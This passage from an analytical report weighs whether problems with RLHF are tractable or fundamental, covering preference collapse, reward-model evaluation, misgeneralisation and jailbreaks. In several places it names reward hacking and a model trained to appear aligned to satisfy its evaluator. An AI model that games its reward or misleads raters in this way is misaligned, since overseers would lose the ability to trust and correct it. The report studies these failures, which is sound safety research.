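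The case against the tractable label is still incomplete by the survey's definition, because a developer could not solve the problem by abandoning RLHF. Training on demonstrations also makes bad behaviour rare but not impossible, so the theorem would apply equally to a model trained that way. But the same is true of several problems that the survey calls fundamental, including misgeneralisation. The practical advice should also be the same. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control the model while it is running, which is the kind of additional safeguard that the survey recommends for fundamental problems. A developer who took "tractable" to mean that more RLHF would be enough would be mistaken.

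### Loss of variety

Mode collapse might be built into RLHF, because reinforcement learning rewards a policy for giving the best-scoring answer every time. Where people's preferences differ, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want the policy to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Their paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, shows that the standard method fails to do this even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

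Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer tea to coffee. Under the standard formula, tea's reward exceeds coffee's by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Without any penalty, the best policy always suggests tea, and it would do the same if the split were 51% to 49%. The usual KL penalty gives these results:

| Base model's probability of suggesting tea | Penalty strength $\beta$ | Trained policy's probability of suggesting tea |
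|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% |

The policy matches people's preferences only in the first row, where the base model has no preference and $\beta$ is 1. In the other two rows, the policy exaggerates the majority's preference or inherits the base model's bias. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the policy practically ignores the minority, preference collapse. They add that stopping training early cannot fully remove the bias, because the objective's optimum is the wrong distribution, and that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family does not remove it either.

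Some of the harm that critics attribute to scalar rewards therefore comes from policy optimisation. In the drinks example, a single number for each answer records the 60–40 split exactly, and the split disappears only when the developer optimises the policy.

Xiao and colleagues fix this by replacing the penalty for distance from the base model with the term $-\ln \pi(x)$, which gives a bonus to answers that the policy rarely produces. Averaged over answers, this term is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its variety. The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, so it suggests tea 60% of the time whatever the base model preferred. They derive the term by working out which regularisers make the policy match the preferences, and prove that, apart from less relevant terms, no other regulariser of this type would work.

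In practice they had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language, because a bonus for variety over all possible text would also favour gibberish. The restricted version produced a smaller mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. Measured by KL divergence, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. More than half of it remained in both models, and the figures measure agreement with a reward model rather than with people.

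The new penalty also weakens the pull towards the base model that protects against errors in the reward model. And matching preferences is the wrong aim for factual questions. If 10% of raters believe a myth, the policy should not repeat it 10% of the time. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should always answer "probably", instead of answering "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth time.

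These are reasons to use the fix selectively, but the problem remains tractable. Training with the new penalty still fits the survey's definition of RLHF. The bias that Xiao and colleagues describe as inherent comes from one replaceable term in the objective, and the remedy is a type the survey proposed, reinforcement learning that aims to match a distribution.

### Checking the reward model

The survey calls the evaluation of reward models tractable because developers can pay for thorough evaluations. But its main text describes an obstacle that money does not remove. Developers use reward models where they don't know the true reward, so they usually evaluate one indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then the signal for both training and evaluation, so the two will tend to fail together.

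Suppose a reward model has learned from attentive raters who approved wrong answers because the answers sounded confident. If the developer spends ten times as much on evaluation and hires more raters like them, most of the new raters will also approve the wrong answers, and the developer will become more certain that the reward model works when it doesn't.

Thoroughness helps if it adds a different signal, as when Wen and colleagues had readers with no time limit determine the right answers. A developer can do the same for a sample of the reward model's training questions, or use planted flaws, programs that check answers, or outcomes that become known later, such as whether a forecast came true. These methods are compatible with RLHF, but they work only where somebody can eventually find out the right answer. The tractable label is therefore correct for ordinary chatbot answers but wrong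 for superhuman work, the survey's main concern, because the developer has no independent signal when nobody can check the answers.

### The argument that all the flaws have one cause

Another line of criticism holds that sorting the problems one by one misses what they have in common. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, lists five structural limitations of RLHF:

1. It shapes a model's outputs and leaves the internal organisation that produces them unconstrained.
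2. It does not scale with autonomy, since people can review only a small share of what an agent does over thousands of steps.
3. Everything depends on a reward model that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations.
4. It assumes that people have stable and coherent preferences.
5. It trains the system to satisfy an evaluator, and appearing aligned may be the easiest way to do that.

Chai argues that all five arise because RLHF corrects behaviour from outside. He compares it to a city with police but no property rights or traffic laws, where order depends on somebody watching every interaction. He proposes instead building a system from modules that compete for computing resources, under rules that put a module at a disadvantage when it behaves in misaligned ways.

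Most of this list restates problems the survey already calls fundamental. The third and fifth items are forms of reward hacking and of misleading raters, and the fourth combines the two difficulties of representing values as a reward. The second extends the problem of hard tasks to work too long to review. Only the first clearly bears on a problem the survey calls tractable, because it would explain why training can make bad behaviour rare while leaving a model vulnerable to unusual inputs.

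The claim about a common cause is weaker than the list. RLHF does change a model's internals, since it adjusts the same parameters that pretraining did, but it selects those changes only by their effect on outputs. Training on demonstrations does the same, so this cannot distinguish RLHF from other ways of training a network. The proposed alternative also needs a measure of performance to decide which modules should get more resources. People who supply that measure can miss things or be misled, and modules can exploit loopholes in a program that supplies it. Chai accepts that no institution guarantees good behaviour, that people would still have to design and monitor the system, and that RLHF is practically indispensable for now.

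The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some remedies labeled tractable depend on the same human ability. The survey separately lists showing raters more of the situation and evaluating reward models more thoroughly, and it labels each tractable, but both depend on people being able to judge what they are shown. If a developer moves from training a chatbot on short answers to training an agent on week-long projects, both remedies weaken, even if the RLHF procedure stays the same.

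## Which tests sort the problems most consistently?

Researchers who call a problem with RLHF fundamental rely on at least five different tests, and they seldom name the one they are using. Two of them can therefore agree on all the evidence and still choose opposite labels. Here are the tests as questions, worded so that a "yes" always makes the problem look more serious:

1. **Resources:** Does the problem remain with unlimited data, rater time and computation? Casper and colleagues rely on this test when they stress that raters missed errors despite having unlimited time. Dutt and colleagues summarise the whole survey this way, as describing errors that persist "even under scaling".
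2. **Replacement:** Does it remain whichever single component the developer replaces, whether the raters, the form of the reward or the training algorithm? Casper and colleagues group their proposed remedies by component. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, do something similar when they sort RLHF's limitations by the assumption that fails.
3. **Proof:** Has anyone proved the problem unavoidable under assumptions that hold in practice? Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, examine a theorem by Petrov and colleagues in this way. It implies that a fairly small model could exist that no safety training would protect from jailbreaks. But the construction needs hand-picked parameters and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knows whether ordinary training would produce such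 a model.
4. **Sharing:** Does every known alignment method have the same problem? *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) checks each of a set of alignment techniques against each of a set of failure modes.
5. **Threshold:** Does the harm stay above a stated limit at any cost the developer can afford? Sahoo and colleagues write such a limit into their definition of robustness, as a minimum acceptable value. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) deals with cost as well. It covers attempts to reduce ten alignment failures, and it tests whether the fixes damaged a model's mathematics, college-level knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

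### Six problems under the five tests

The verdicts in this table are this report's analysis. Only the labels in the last column come from the survey's Appendix B. "Likely" marks verdicts a reasonable reader could dispute.

| Problem | Resources | Replacement | Proof | Sharing | Threshold | Survey's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rater mistakes | Likely no | No | No | No | No | Tractable |
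| Judging superhuman work | Likely yes | Unknown | No | Likely yes | Unknown | Fundamental |
| One reward for a diverse society | Yes | Likely yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on who judges the harm | Fundamental |
| Reward misgeneralisation | Likely no | Likely yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the use | Fundamental |
| Reward hacking | Likely yes | Likely yes | Likely yes | No | Depends on the use | Fundamental |
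| Adversarial exploitability | Likely no | Likely yes | Likely yes | Yes | Depends on the attacker | Tractable |

**Rater mistakes.** Unlimited time would prevent mistakes made in haste, but not misconceptions that most raters share. The verdict is still "likely no" because Casper and colleagues define rater mistakes as those caused by limited time, attention or care.

**Superhuman work.** The verdict of the resources test is open to dispute. A mathematician with unlimited time might eventually follow a proof that baffles everyone today, but Casper and colleagues expect people to judge very hard work badly even with perfect information and extra time. The verdict of the replacement test is unknown because nobody has measured how well raters with AI assistants judge such work. For the sharing test, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that RLHF will probably break down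 early in many domains if evaluating outputs isn't much easier than producing them. It also reports no demonstration that AI raters work when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates. Imitating human experts avoids the problem only by excluding superhuman work, which no expert can demonstrate. Nobody can apply the threshold test, because it requires counting errors that nobody can recognise.

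**A diverse society.** The replacement verdict is "likely yes" because groups with separate rewards would still have to share one policy. The proofs mainly assume that people's preferences differ, and the survey cites three studies in which raters agreed with one another, or with researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) supports the "yes" on whether other methods share the problem. It argues that RLHF and three other approaches have structural failures that better data or algorithms would not remove. The other three are Constitutional AI (a model judges answers against written principles), inverse reinforcement learning (a system infers a reward from human behaviour) and assistance games (a person and an AI act together, but only the person knows the reward). Part of its case against RLHF is that developers freeze the reward model before optimising against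 it. That point is weaker than the one about disagreement, since developers do collect new feedback and train new reward models. The verdict on the threshold test depends on who judges the harm, because a compromise that suits a majority may be intolerable to the people it overrules.

**Reward misgeneralisation.** The verdict under resources is "likely no", even though the survey calls this problem fundamental because data are finite. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine a dataset of every possible question and answer, which would leave the reward model nothing to guess. They give the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA model as 32,000 word pieces, which allows about $10^{450}$ different answers of 100 pieces. Even for a single question, a million rated answers would cover only about $10^{-444}$ of these. The verdict is "likely no" only because the resources test assumes the developer could have this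 impossible dataset. The replacement verdict is "likely yes" because a policy trained without a reward model still has to generalise from limited examples.

**Reward hacking.** Unlimited data would not close the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them. Hacking has persisted both in training without a reward model and in training scored by a program. Imitation would eliminate it, which is why the entry under sharing is "no", but a developer who switched to imitation would no longer be doing RLHF.

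The proof verdict relies on the theorem by Skalse and colleagues about unhackable proxies, which covers finite environments where the reward depends on the current state and action. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation in these terms, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Answers have a maximum length, so the number of states is enormous but finite. The verdict is only "likely" because a policy may never exploit a hackable proxy.

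With unlimited computation, a developer could address adversarial exploitability by testing every input up to a fixed length and training against all the failures. No realistic search comes close to covering those inputs, and replacing the raters, reward or algorithm has not yet made any language model robust. The verdict on the proof test follows Wolf and colleagues, whose assumption about mixtures of good and bad behaviour held roughly for the one model they tested.

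The threshold depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend that researchers choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report results for each.

### Where the tests disagree

The resources and replacement tests give opposite answers for both misgeneralisation and adversarial exploitability. No new component is known to help with either problem, and only an impossible amount of data or computation would. Both are problems of coverage, and their rows differ only in the degree of doubt about the proof and in what the threshold depends on. Casper and colleagues nevertheless call misgeneralisation fundamental and adversarial exploitability tractable.

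The resources test matches the survey's labels most closely, differing only on misgeneralisation. But it labels adversarial exploitability "tractable" by assuming unlimited computation, whereas Casper and colleagues expect ordinary robust optimisation to address the problem. The replacement test differs from the survey only on adversarial exploitability, though it doesn't classify superhuman work. It stays closest to the survey's definition, because a problem that remains after every change of component within RLHF is one that RLHF cannot overcome. It is therefore probably the best single test for sorting problems *of RLHF*, provided that its users specify which replacements still count as RLHF.

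The proof test does not classify judging superhuman work as a fundamental problem, even though it fits the survey's definition of one better than any other problem does. Results about averages and distributions are easier to prove than results about the limits of a person's understanding, so a missing proof is weak evidence that a problem is tractable.

Asking whether other methods share a problem raises a different difficulty. A shared problem looks worse, but under the survey's definition it is less a limitation of RLHF. On this point, reward hacking, which imitation avoids, fits the definition better than the conflict between people's values.

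### What each test is good for

The resources and replacement tests are the most useful for choosing research because they suggest what to change. If more data or more careful rating shrinks a problem, a laboratory can pay for that. If a different type of feedback or reward removes the problem, researchers should work on that component. When neither more resources nor a replacement helps, as with coverage, research on detecting unfamiliar inputs may be more useful than further improving training.

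A developer who wants to know whether to add safeguards needs the threshold test. Suppose that 5% of users' questions are unlike anything in the training data. On these, the reward model scores a harmful answer one point above a safe one. On the other 95%, it correctly scores the better answer one point higher. Before training, the policy picks either answer half the time. Chaudhari and colleagues use the standard formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty to analyse situations like this, and it gives the following results:

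| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Better answer on familiar questions | Harmful answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7% |
| No training at all | 50% | 2.5% |

A stronger penalty reduces the harm but also removes much of the improvement, a tradeoff that Chaudhari and colleagues point out in general terms. No penalty strength brings harmful answers below 2.5%. If the limit is 1%, the developer needs something else, such as a filter that refers unfamiliar questions to a person.

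The sharing test helps in choosing that safeguard, because AI raters would be a poor backup for human raters if both approve the same persuasive errors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* also notes that companies want RLHF anyway because it makes their products more helpful and less offensive, so unwillingness to pay for safety isn't likely to stop them using it. Companies don't have that reason to adopt safeguards that users never notice.

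Someone judging a company's claim that RLHF suffices should first ask whether the company means that the model will never fail or that failures are rare enough. A proof or a single successful jailbreak can refute the first claim. The second needs a threshold and a measurement that doesn't depend on the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that developers can normally verify only that the trained policy scores higher on the *learned* reward, which may mean nothing where that reward is wrong.

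### Perfect and adequate alignment

A theorem that no RLHF system can be perfect still allows an error rate of one in a billion, which would be acceptable for many uses.

Sahoo and colleagues claim their result for a representation error $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 and a failure probability $\delta$ below 0.001. They estimate that current systems have an $\varepsilon$ above 0.3 across cultures and a $\delta$ of 0.1 to 0.2, so a developer could improve a system greatly and still be far from the range the claim covers. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ were good enough, their formula, taken at face value, would require 5,000 times fewer operations than at the 0.01 and 0.001 thresholds. Because the number of operations doubles with each dimension of context, removing about 12 dimensions would reduce it by as much.

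Covering fewer contexts is therefore the more powerful way to relax the requirement, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest it. A developer could test for 100 realistic scenarios instead of $2^{100}$ possible ones, and aim to represent about 30 core values, such as human rights, instead of a million cultural preferences. Someone would have to choose which dangers and which people's values to leave out, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ethical choice. If the theorem is right, some such choice is necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that every choice would be unacceptable.

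A different kind of theorem could settle the matter if it gave the size of the error that no method can avoid, in units that people can compare with an acceptable limit. Chakraborty and colleagues' lower bound for groups with unusual preferences has this form. If the bound exceeded the loss a group could reasonably accept, no policy trained on a single pooled reward would be adequate for that group. But nobody has calculated the bound's constants for a deployed model, so for now it shows only that a gap exists, not how large it is.

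### Grading problems without two labels

Anwar and colleagues list 18 "foundational" challenges for large language models. They call a challenge foundational if failing to overcome it would make it highly difficult to assure that a model is safe and aligned. By assurance they mean any way of providing evidence, including tests of behaviour and scientific understanding of the model. Their criterion therefore concerns evidence, unlike the survey's, which concerns method, because a model might be safe enough even if its developer has no good way to show it.

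Several people, including Usman Anwar and Stephen Casper, worked on both papers. Jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) together make up one of the 18 challenges, though the survey classifies adversarial exploitability as tractable. The two classifications are compatible because Anwar and colleagues chose challenges partly for being ready for research. They break the challenges into more than 200 research questions, each roughly big enough for a graduate thesis. Their scheme avoids the dispute over what counts as RLHF, but it doesn't show which challenges are worst because it puts all 18 in one class.

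Anwar and colleagues are more cautious about whether making a model safer must reduce its performance. Constitutional AI reportedly improved on standard RLHF in both respects, but image classifiers have long lost accuracy when developers made them robust to attack, and other researchers argue that language models face an unavoidable trade-off too. Anwar and colleagues leave the question open and recommend studying what causes these trade-offs, which could show whether a better method would remove them.

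The analysis by Chaudhari and colleagues, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2025, traces each limitation to an assumption rather than labeling its severity. The assumptions are that a reward function can express a person's goals, that a model can learn this function, that feedback reveals it accurately, and that one fixed number per answer is enough. This makes it easier to see what a remedy would have to change. For example, raters judge only complete answers, which Chaudhari and colleagues call an inherent constraint of text because people rarely give feedback on half a sentence. The reward therefore arrives only at the end, which slows learning. Even an inherent constraint can leave room for improvement, however. They suggest that ideas from linguistics might help to collect feedback on parts of answers, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments that collected such feedback.

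Ulurmak and Kurban's 2026 survey rates the evidence from each study, rather than the problem itself, as high, moderate or low confidence. It also records the conditions under which a result held, such as the number of attempts in a jailbreak test. This makes it possible to describe a severe problem as having weak evidence, which the labels "tractable" and "fundamental" can't do. But the ratings don't indicate how much harm to expect, and Ulurmak and Kurban describe them as aids to comparison, not formal measures of certainty.

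*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests dividing failures into those researchers can measure and those they can't. Its results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can detect, and it warns that they may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. By this standard, careless rating and many jailbreaks count as measurable, but failures on superhuman work do not. Even measurable failures may not have lasting fixes. The paper did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the fixes may have harmed abilities that nobody measured.
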